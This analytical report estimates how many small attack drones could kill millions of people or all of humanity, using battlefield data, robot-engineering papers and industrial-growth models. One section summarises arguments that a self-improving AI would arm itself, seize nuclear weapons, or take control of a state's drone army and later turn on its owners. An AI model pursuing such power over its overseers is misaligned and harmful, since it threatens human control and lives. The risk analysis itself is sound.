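In 2019, Jafferis, Helbling and colleagues at Harvard flew a successor to the RoboBee without a power cord. Its solar cells needed light about three times brighter than normal sunlight, according to The Boston Globe's *Harvard researchers unveil new robot ‘bee’ that can fly* (2019). *Acrobatics at the insect-scale*, by Kim, Hsiao and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a much more durable robot, which gets its power and control signals from outside. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this robot as evidence that agile winged drones can already be the size of a bumblebee.

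*An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system achieves sustained self-stabilizing and controllable flight* describes FVW-Fly, a Chinese robot that carries a battery, and claims the first sustained flight without a cord by a flapping-wing robot under a gram. In *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*, Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) solved a different part of the problem by fitting sensors and a computer to a slightly heavier robot.

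| Robot | Weight | Longest flight | Power | Sensors and computer on board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard's RoboBee X-Wing, 2019 | 0.09 g without its solar cells | a couple of seconds | Solar cells, in very bright light | No |
| MIT's durable robot, 2025 | 0.75 g | 1,000 seconds | By wire | No |
| FVW-Fly | 0.98 g | more than 240 seconds | Battery | None reported |
| MIT and Cornell's robot, 2026 | 1.29 g | 30 seconds, or 10 seconds using its own computer | By wire | Yes |

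The last robot flew for 30 seconds outside the laboratory's motion-tracking system and landed on a sunflower, but a person steered it with a joystick and a desktop computer did the calculations. According to Discover Magazine's *Bumblebee-Sized Robot Uses Its Own "Brain" to Fly*, it still had its power wires when the work appeared in *Science Robotics*. Before this robot, the smallest aircraft that could do all its own sensing and computing weighed 18 grams.

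Even smaller robots depend more on outside equipment. *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots*, by Sui, Yue and colleagues, reports controlled flights by a 21-milligram robot driven by an external magnetic field. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control* (2026) describes a 95-milligram robot that its researchers could control precisely in flight, but it was so light that gusts and even the tension in its power wire disturbed it badly.

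### Combining battery, sensors and payload

The 1.29-gram robot generates enough lift for a total weight of about 2.45 grams, 1.9 times its own. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a battery and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, for a total of 2.3 to 2.8 grams. The robot would then barely take off, or not take off at all. They expect to solve this by making it 15 to 35% larger. Their estimate includes no weight for a weapon, and none of these robots has carried one.

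A battery would also run down quickly. The robot uses about 2.16 watts when it hovers, and a gram of good lithium battery stores roughly 900 joules, so a one-gram battery would last about seven minutes (900 / 2.16 ≈ 417 seconds), or less once the robot had to lift the battery's weight. Kim and colleagues estimate that their soft artificial muscles are about a fifth as efficient as robots that use piezoelectric ceramics to move their wings. But those ceramics are brittle, and a small knock can break them.

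Bees fly for kilometres, so physics allows a machine this small to fly much farther. But bees run on sugar, which stores more than 15 times as much energy per gram as a lithium battery. According to 24 Kanal, which retells a feature from the journal Science, the CIA built a one-gram mechanical dragonfly with a miniature gas engine in the 1970s. It flew 200 metres, but a light crosswind was enough to blow it off course.

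FVW-Fly would go about as far. At one metre a second, slightly faster than the 1.29-gram robot's top speed in tests, it would cover 240 metres in four minutes. A drone with that range could search at most 0.18 square kilometres around its starting point, so covering the world's land outside Antarctica would take about 750 million starting points, compared with more than 10 million for the drones with a 2-kilometre range in Turchin's model. Outdoors, FVW-Fly would often cover less distance, since even a light breeze is faster than one metre a second.

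Finding people would be harder still. The sensors on the 1.29-gram robot point downwards and measure its height and movement, so they cannot recognise anything. Most of its test flights took place less than 10 centimetres above the ground. Hsiao and colleagues think that a later version could carry a small camera and plan its own route. That would be a large step, but the robot would still be far from able to pick out a person across a street. It also could not get through a closed window.

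YuFeng (Kevin) Chen, who leads the MIT laboratory, expects a fully autonomous insect-sized robot to fly outside a laboratory for the first time within two years, 24 Kanal reports. He intends such robots for pollination and industrial inspection, according to Infobae's *El MIT crea el primer microrobot volador con sensores y computadora propios* (2026). His forecast is plausible, since engineers have now demonstrated the main parts separately. But a first flight might last a few minutes on a calm day, so it would be little evidence of whether billions of such machines could reach people trying to avoid them.

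### AI that speeds up research

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is about what might follow an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI does research and so speeds up progress in everything else. The limits of today's robots therefore don't refute it. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would then start to grow far faster than it ever has.

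They calculate that a roughly thousandfold increase in research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They raise the requirement to ten thousandfold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, which extra thinking cannot replace. Their lowest projection for the ten years after AI reaches human level is a ten-billion-fold increase, so even large errors in the other assumptions might not change the result. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

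Research effort would not speed up every field equally, which weakens the case for rapid progress in drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics and computing, and slower progress wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Insect-sized robots probably fall in between. Kim and colleagues could test a wing hinge to failure in a few minutes, and simulations helped them design a better one. But an experienced engineer needs about a week to assemble one of the MIT robots, and batteries have improved slowly for decades even though many companies would profit from better ones.

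If a century of progress happened in ten years, it would be reasonable to expect small drones with useful range and vision. Whether progress will be that fast depends mostly on how quickly AI improves, which we can't determine by studying drones.

### Factories that build factories

Even with a design for an insect-sized drone, factories would still have to make billions of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could remove this limit too. Until now, machines have needed people to run them, so each additional machine has brought a smaller gain. If robots could do almost all skilled manual work, they could mine materials, make parts and build more factories and robots, and industry could keep doubling until it ran short of natural resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

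They give several estimates of how fast it could go.

- New power stations and high-tech factories take 1 to 3 years to build. If an automated factory could build another in two years, and three quarters of all factories did nothing else, their number would double about every 2.5 years.
- A robot that costs 100,000 dollars and works almost around the clock might do work worth 250,000 dollars a year. After 25,000 dollars of running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so reinvested income could double the number of robots in that time.
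- Fruit flies, which also have to build complicated bodies, can double their total mass in under a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that industry would match this, but they use it to argue that peak growth could be very fast.

To see what these rates would mean, suppose that factories make 10 million drones a year, which is about what Zelensky claims for Ukraine. After one doubling they make 20 million a year, after two 40 million, and after ten about 10 billion, or more than one for each person alive. If every drone goes into storage, the stock after time t is:

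stock = P × T / ln 2 × (2^(t/T) − 1)

P is the starting output per year and T is the doubling time in years. The table gives the time needed to build one drone per person and, as a harder hypothetical case, 100 per person.

| Output doubles every | Basis for the rate | 8.3 billion drones | 830 billion drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 years | Factories that build factories | 20 years | 36 years |
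| 1 year | Roughly the growth of Ukraine's FPV output in 2026 | 9 years | 16 years |
| 6 months | Robots that pay for themselves | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1 week | Fruit flies in ideal conditions | 15 weeks | 22 weeks |

The last two columns are close because a hundredfold increase in drones adds fewer than seven doublings. Under this kind of growth, needing many drones per death would delay an attacker but not stop one. Most of the objections to Turchin's cost model would be much weaker, but distance, shelter and finding people would remain obstacles because they don't depend only on the number of drones.

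### Evidence for and against such growth

Small drones provide some evidence that production can grow quickly. Ukraine's yearly drone output rose about 900-fold between 2022 and 2025, which is nearly ten doublings in three years, or one every three to four months. American factories also expanded quickly in the Second World War, from about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 to more than 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in five years. Both countries achieved this growth without robots that could replace workers.

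But in both cases, existing industry mostly switched to a new product instead of growing. Ukrainian workshops assemble drones from motors, batteries and electronics that existing factories, many of them Chinese, already knew how to make, and American car makers switched to making aircraft. This kind of growth slows as the capacity left to convert runs out. The doubling time of Ukraine's FPV output has already risen from under four months to about a year in 2026. The world economy, which has no outside capacity to convert, takes more than 20 years to double.

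Prices also partly support MacAskill and Moorhouse. Solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while the total installed has grown more than 100,000-fold. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold rise in output, to a billion robots a year, would make them about 97.5% cheaper. Costs fall when demand is strong, but the drop in solar prices took almost half a century.

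The argument from robots that pay for themselves is less convincing. It depends on the assumptions that each new robot earns as much as the first and that robots could do everything needed to make more robots. The billionth robot would earn far less than the first if the work it could do had become cheap. A single step that still needed people, such as making advanced chips, would also hold back all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that outside investment would continue only until the market was saturated. They describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", and they expect growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

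Their fastest factory, Tesla's plant in Shanghai, took ten months to build, and it relied on suppliers that already existed. An economy that doubled every six months would have to build factories, and the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply them, faster than that. Permits would add delays, although MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry.

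No economy has ever grown this way, so the case rests on analogies and simple calculations. A doubling time of two or three years is much more plausible than one of weeks, because it requires only current building speeds and robots good enough to replace workers. If output doubled every two or three years, the first 8.3 billion drones would take about two decades to build.

Such growth could also let defenders build interceptors and sensors at the same pace, unless one country had pulled far ahead. A country with that much industry would have other ways to kill, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that it could build vastly more nuclear weapons. A catastrophe caused by drones alone also requires superintelligence to come late, as Turchin recognised, but the AI needed to run automated factories might arrive only shortly before superintelligence, or even after it.

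### An AI that arms itself

Drones might still matter after advanced AI arrives if the AI itself used them. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that almost any AI with far-reaching goals would need weapons. They build on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. An AI whose goals covered the whole Earth would come into conflict with its makers, states, and other teams building AI, and would need the means to defeat them even if its final goal was to help people.

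Turchin and Denkenberger also report a reply by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who contributed the idea for their paper. He thinks an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because everyone would see it. It would more probably seize existing nuclear weapons or develop something small and sophisticated, perhaps a biological weapon. They respond by defining militarisation broadly, as the creation of anything that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. This protects their main claim but leaves it with very little bearing on drones, since a computer virus would also count.

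Yampolskiy's objection is strong against the idea of a secret drone force. Building billions of drones would require mines, factories and transport, which other governments could bomb while the force was still small. An AI able to hide all this could probably find an easier weapon.

Turchin and Denkenberger give a better answer elsewhere in their chapter, where they expect an AI that works with its owners to advance faster than one that has to escape them first. They think those owners would probably be military. Such an AI would not need to hide a drone force, because a state would openly build one and give the AI control of it, and the AI could turn against its owners later. Turchin and Denkenberger also think an AI with a huge technological lead could win without killing anyone, whereas AIs of similar strength would have to invest in more destructive hardware. Drones would therefore matter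 most in a slow contest between rival AIs.

People could also seize an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the possible culprits as enemy states, employees of the companies that build the weapons, and leaders who turn the army on their own country. They point out that hacking an automated force, unlike bombing it, gives the attacker its power as well as disabling it. They think a leading AI company could even build an automated army from scratch, though only after an industrial explosion.

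Seizing today's drones would give an attacker limited killing power. Ten million small drones, about a year of Ukraine's output, would kill 2.5 million people at four drones per death, but only 100,000 to 250,000 at the 40 to 100 drones built per death on Ukraine's front line. The 2.5 million figure would also require every drone to be ready to fly and close to people who had no warning. Most drones are in boxes or near one front, and soldiers have to charge, arm and launch them, so a hacker who controlled all the software would still need those soldiers to cooperate. The hacker would no longer need them if machines took over the storage and launching as well.

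## How the threshold can be estimated from these cases

Ten million drones would kill 10 million people on Turchin's simplest assumptions and 5 million on Aguirre's, but perhaps as few as 100,000 at the rate seen on Ukraine's front line. The same formula, deaths = N × r × s × h × k, gives all three results. They differ by up to a factor of 100 because the inputs vary from case to case.

### What each case assumed or measured

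Turchin and Aguirre assumed their numbers. The other numbers come from war records. The table includes V-1s because Germany aimed them at a city.

| Case | Drones (N) | Brought near people (r) | Survive faults and defences (s) | Hit (h) | Deaths per hit (k) | Drones per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin, 2018 | 10 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Aguirre, 2020 | 200,000 | 100%, at double the cost | 50%, including misses | counted in s | 1 | 2 |
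| Ukraine's front line, 2026 | 6.5–7.3 million | about 50% | 69% | 62% | 0.25–0.57 if the target is a soldier | 40–100 |
| Russia's long-range raids, October 2026 | 6,473 | nearly 100% | 25% | unknown | at most 0.11, including misses | 37 or more |
| Germany's V-1s, 1944 | about 10,000 | nearly 100% | 24% | unknown | 2.5, including misses | 1.6 |

For the front line, r is the number of missions Ukrainian crews flew in April divided by average monthly FPV production. The values of s and h come from Jajcay's team, which lost 31% of its sorties to jamming and hit the target on 43% of all sorties, or 62% of those not jammed. Multiplying r, s and h gives about 0.21 hits for each drone built. Only about one verified hit in six was on a soldier, so killing or wounding one soldier should take about 29 drones. This is reasonably close to the direct count of 22 to 24.

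Aguirre's estimate is more realistic than the final column suggests. He assumed that half the drones would succeed, and Jajcay's team managed 43%. The front-line ratio is 20 to 50 times higher mainly because of unused drones, drones used on other targets, and soldiers who survived. Some of these factors would not apply to an attack on a crowd. Two drones per death is therefore probably too low, but not absurd for a first attack on people who had no warning.

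The cases also differ on how often a hit kills. Forces News' *Drone kills* cites British figures of 1.2 million Russian casualties since 2022 and estimates of close to a quarter of a million dead. These figures imply about one death in every five casualties, which supports the lower end of the front-line range. But the British total may include light wounds, which Ukraine's defence ministry leaves out, so the share of deaths among the casualties the ministry counts should be somewhat higher.

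Nobody has measured r for an attack on a scattered population, because no case in the table involved searching for people who might be anywhere.

Cost figures vary just as widely. According to the Kyiv Independent (2026), Ukraine's procurement agency awarded drone contracts worth 7.5 billion dollars in the first half of 2026. The monthly figures in *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* add up to 181,346 casualties over the same six months. That works out to about 41,000 dollars per casualty, almost 40 times the average Brovdi gives for his crews. But the contracts also pay for drones that Ukraine had yet to receive, and probably for types that don't attack soldiers, so 41,000 dollars reflects the cost of the wider drone war more than the cost of killing someone.

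### The four levels at three ratios

The table applies three ratios to the present population. The last, 23 drones per casualty, comes from the front line. It counts the seriously wounded as well as the dead, so each death there took more than 23 drones on average.

| Level | 1 drone per death | 2 drones per death | At least 23 drones per death | Years of output at 10 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
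| 1 million deaths | 1 million | 2 million | 23 million | 0.1 to 2.3 |
| 10 million deaths | 10 million | 20 million | 230 million | 1 to 23 |
| Half of humanity | 4.15 billion | 8.3 billion | 95 billion | 415 to 9,500 |
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | 16.6 billion | 190 billion | 830 to 19,000 |

The number of drones is no longer the obstacle to an attack that kills a million people. Ukraine builds a million drones in about five weeks, and even at 23 drones per death, it could build enough in a little over two years. The missing elements are a way to bring millions of small drones near people outside a war zone, software that would let a few people control them, a target with weak defences, and a government that wants to do it. Ten million deaths is a borderline case. It would take two years of Ukraine's output at two drones per death, but more than 20 years at 23 per death, or about 12 if Ukraine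 reaches its target of 20 million drones a year.

The two highest levels would also require more drones than exist. If the world made drones as fast as it makes phones, about 1.2 billion a year, it would need 3.5 to 80 years to make enough to kill half of humanity and 7 to 160 years to make enough to kill everyone. Only something like the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would make production on this scale practical.

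### A combined estimate

Neither Aguirre's ratio nor the front-line ratio fits an attack on civilians. A better range comes from estimating each term separately, using wartime evidence where it exists, under both easy and hard conditions for an attacker.

| Term | Easy conditions | Hard conditions | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0.8 | 0.5 | An assumption; the share of Ukraine's FPV drones that flew |
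| s | 0.75 | 0.25 | No defences, but a quarter of drones are faulty, as in Jajcay's team; Russia's raids in October |
| h | 0.6 | 0.6 | Jajcay's hit rate once jamming losses are removed |
| k | 1 | 0.25 | Every hit kills; one casualty in four dies |
| Drones per death | 3 | 53 | 1 / (r × s × h × k) |

A million deaths would therefore take roughly 3 to 53 million drones. Ten million would take 28 to 530 million at the same ratio, though the ratio would probably change. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 12 drones per death, but this figure is no more reliable than either end, because each end combines evidence from different drones and targets.

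Within this range, the share of hits that kill affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of four. The share of drones that survive changes it by a factor of three, and r by only 1.6, because both columns describe people the attacker can already reach. If only 5% of the drones could be brought near people, the range would rise to 44 to 533 drones per death, or 44 to 533 million drones for a million deaths. For an attack on several continents with today's small drones, even 5% may be too high. The threshold for a global catastrophe therefore depends more on the drones' location than on their number.

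### Why the ratio would rise during an attack

The people easiest to kill would die first and the rest would take shelter or flee, so each further death would take more drones. Something similar may have happened at the front. Dividing the monthly strikes in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) by the number of soldiers hit gives 3.6 strikes per soldier in January and 7.4 in June, though some of the increase came from crews attacking more vehicles and drones.

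To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that humanity falls into four groups, that the ratios from the combined estimate hold for the two easiest to reach, and that much higher ratios hold for the other two.

| Group | Share of humanity | Drones per death | Drones needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoors and without warning | 10% | 3 | 2.5 billion |
| Indoors in towns and cities | 60% | 53 | 264 billion |
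| Scattered across the countryside | 29% | 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| Remote, at sea or in strong shelters | 1% | 10,000 | 830 billion |

The total is about 2.3 trillion drones, or 277 per death. Multiplying the first day's ratio by the world's population would give an estimate of 25 billion, about 1% of the total. The least accessible 1% of people would require more than a third of all the drones. The exact numbers mean little, but in any realistic version of this example, most of the drones would go to people who are hard to find.

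A long campaign would also disrupt the drone factories. If output started at 10 million drones a year and attacks halved it every year, all the later years together would add only another 10 million. The attacker would then depend mostly on drones it had built before the war. Ukraine and Russia have both greatly increased production while under attack, which is evidence against this, but both buy parts from China, which is at peace. In a war large enough to kill billions of people, there might be no such supplier, and many of the people who mine materials, make chips and run ports would be among the dead.

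### The last survivors

Killing everyone would require almost no failures. If an attack missed one person in a million, 8,300 people would survive, more than the extinction threshold of 5,000 used in the forecasting exercise described by Karger.

Sending more drones would kill fewer additional people than simple probability suggests. If each drone had a 36% chance of killing its target, as under the easy conditions above, and every attempt were independent, 33 attempts per person would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. But the attempts would not be independent. Someone on an island beyond the drones' range, in a deep mine, or on a ship that nobody had found would survive every attempt for the same reason. More drones of the same kind would only increase the number of attempts on people already within reach.

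Turchin answers that other weapons or a later collapse could kill the last survivors. This cannot be turned into a number of drones, because whether a few thousand people survived would depend on their food, health and ability to have children.

### Deaths from hunger, cold and disease

Drones can also kill people indirectly, which would lower the number of drones needed. After a Russian drone and missile attack in late November 2025, more than 500,000 energy customers in Kyiv lost power, and officials in the city and its region reported at least three deaths, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025). Nobody has a good figure for later deaths from such power cuts, so the evidence has to come from other wars.

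*Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (Jawad, Hone and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates, excluding battle deaths, in 193 countries from 1990 to 2017. Each additional battle death per 100,000 people was associated with about 1.8 additional civilian deaths per 100,000 the following year (margin of error 0.6 to 3.0). The effect was clear only for wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The paper estimates a total of 29.4 million civilian deaths, about 21 million of them from infectious disease, poor nutrition, and conditions affecting mothers and newborn babies.

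*The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* compares that total with about 50,000 battle deaths a year in conflicts involving states, or 1.4 million over the same 28 years. That would be 21 indirect deaths for each direct one, rather than 1.8. The higher ratio is probably misleading, because the total seems to add the same average rise, 81.5 deaths per 100,000 people, to every country at war, however small the war. In a country of 200 million, a conflict that killed 1,000 people would add 163,000 deaths to the total.

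Two other ratios lie between these. *How Death Outlives War* (Savell, 2023) estimates that 3.6 to 3.8 million of at least 4.5 to 4.7 million deaths in post-9/11 war zones were indirect, or about four for each direct death. Savell did not measure this ratio. According to New Kontinent, records were largely unavailable, so she used an existing estimate from the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, a UN-backed body. In the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, studies found that about 95% of deaths had causes other than weapons, which implies 19 indirect deaths for each direct one.

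The table shows how these ratios would change the number of drones needed to cause 10 million total deaths, assuming 3 to 53 drones per direct death.

| Indirect deaths per direct death | Direct deaths needed | Drones needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 million | 28–530 million |
| 1.8 (Jawad and colleagues) | 3.6 million | 10–190 million |
| 4 (the ratio Savell used) | 2 million | 6–110 million |
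| 19 (Congo) | 500,000 | 1.4–27 million |

Indirect deaths could therefore lower the threshold by a factor of 3 to 20, about as much as the difference between easy and hard conditions. If the Congo ratio applied, Ukraine could in less than three years build enough drones to cause 10 million deaths.

The high proportion of indirect deaths in the Congo war probably would not apply to a sudden attack. That war went on for years in a poor country with little health care, and people died because fighting kept them from their fields and clinics. Most of the killing was done with guns, but the number of rifles would be a poor basis for estimating the death toll. A city that lost power for a few days and then received help would have far fewer indirect deaths. Maas and colleagues found it unclear whether attacks on critical infrastructure could kill more than a million people, and noted that such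 attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons.

Indirect deaths are hard to count even in a closely studied war. For Gaza, *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime* projects that the collapse of health care greatly increased deaths from chronic illness, especially heart disease, in the first ten months. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* covers only direct deaths, so it treats its figures as a probable lower limit.

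In a worldwide war the ratio could be higher than in any of these cases, since no country at peace would be left to send food and medicine. But indirect deaths would do little to help an attacker kill the last survivors. People who grow their own food, use little electricity and live far from any city are the least likely to starve when trade stops, and they are also among the hardest for drones to reach.

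### Capability and probability

The evidence so far concerns what an attacker could do, and battlefield evidence is little help in estimating how likely anyone is to do it. The physicist Adrian Kent examined a similar problem in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), which reviews claims that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. He stresses that an upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it. The Moon's survival of natural collisions for billions of years shows that the risk is below a certain value, but not what it is.

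For drones, even the upper limit is weak. Armies have had millions of small attack drones for only about three years, and nobody has used them to massacre a million people. If such attacks happened at random at a constant rate, three years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. The record is therefore compatible with almost any probability that people seriously propose.

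Kent also warns against invented figures. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere were more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up, because the analysis gave no probability. Turchin's 1% estimate for human extinction by drones has the same weakness. The figure matters a great deal for policy, because a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people means 83 million expected deaths, and Turchin's range of 0.1% to 10% means anywhere from 8.3 million to 830 million.

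Even a small drone force could cause a global catastrophe indirectly, by helping to trigger a nuclear war. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumes it would kill 1 to 7 billion people. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, expected deaths would rise by 500,000 to 150 million. Aguirre chose the increase of a tenth as an illustration, and the result changes in proportion to it. But even a much smaller increase could outweigh the direct risk from drones.

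The probability may also depend on how quickly weapons spread. Turchin mentions Akop Nazaretian's argument that societies generally become less aggressive as their weapons become more dangerous, but can destroy themselves if the weapons arrive too fast for customs to adapt. This is a loose historical generalisation with little evidence behind it. If it is right, the speed of Ukraine's 900-fold rise in drone output may be more worrying than the total number produced.

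### Signs that the threshold is getting closer

Kent thought people should agree on acceptable limits before an experiment's organisers become committed to it. People should also agree on limits for drone forces before governments build them, because a government that already has a large force will have reasons to call it safe. The levels in the last column are rough judgements based on the estimates above, and no government or international body has adopted them.

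| Sign | Late 2026 | Level that would matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks | Unknown; Ukraine builds about 10 million drones a year, mostly for use in the war | One state keeps several million armed drones ready in peacetime |
| Range | Small drones reach a few tens of kilometres; Russia orders about 100,000 long-range drones a year | A state builds more than a million long-range drones a year |
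| Time without supervision | Minutes in the known attacks | Days, with machines doing the recharging and repairs |
| Interception rate | 75% to 83% of Russia's long-range drones in Ukraine in October and late November | Below 50% for several months |
| Doctrine | Ukraine forbids autonomous attacks on people | A major military permits them, or treats civilians as targets |

Production is easier to observe than stocks. Ukraine's average monthly output of FPV drones exceeds the number of missions its crews flew in April by 313,000 to 393,000. Storing the whole surplus would add about 4 million drones a year, which is above the lower end of the range for a million deaths. But many of those drones are faulty or in training units, and Ukraine is fighting for its survival. A similar stockpile would be harder to explain in a country at peace.

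A large stock matters much less if the drones can't fly far. The Kyiv Independent reports a "kill zone" reaching 20 kilometres, which endangers soldiers but leaves most people in the world out of reach. The number of long-range drones is a better measure of the global threat. The level in the table is based on the 1.6 million drones that would kill a million people if they were as deadly as the V-1s.

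How long drones can work without people, and over how large an area, is a much better guide to the threshold than the number of drones with some form of AI, which could give a false alarm. Germany is paying for 50,000 FPV drones for Ukraine whose software follows and hits moving targets in the last part of the flight, according to Finance.ua's *Украина будет производить 20 млн дронов в год*. They make up about 0.5% of a year's Ukrainian output, and the share could grow quickly without any drone operating alone for more than a few minutes. The number of weapon types is also a poor guide. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that had already found 49 deployed systems able to attack targets without an operator, when mass-produced attack drones hardly existed.

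Interception rates can change within months, so monthly counts are more reliable than an official's general claim. Zelensky claimed in July that Ukrainian interceptors were shooting down at least 90% of Shaheds, according to *We are already producing 10 million drones a year*. By October the monthly rate was 75%. A fall from 90% to 75% means that 2.5 times as many get through. Observers should also compare small raids with large ones, because simulations by Clark and colleagues suggest that a defence can fail suddenly once an attack passes a certain size.

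Doctrine is the hardest sign to measure, but it may matter most for the two lower levels, since the drones needed for at least the lowest could exist within a few years. Useful evidence would include military rules on autonomous attacks, punishments for pilots who hunt civilians, and the kinds of target listed in captured software. A target list that included people, or people of a particular appearance, would be much more alarming than the list of objects found in the Zaporizhzhia drone. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that sensors could select victims by perceived age, gender, race, ethnicity or religious dress. The UN's monthly counts are a cruder measure, but many civilian deaths from short-range drones in a place with no front line would be strong evidence that someone was using them against the population.
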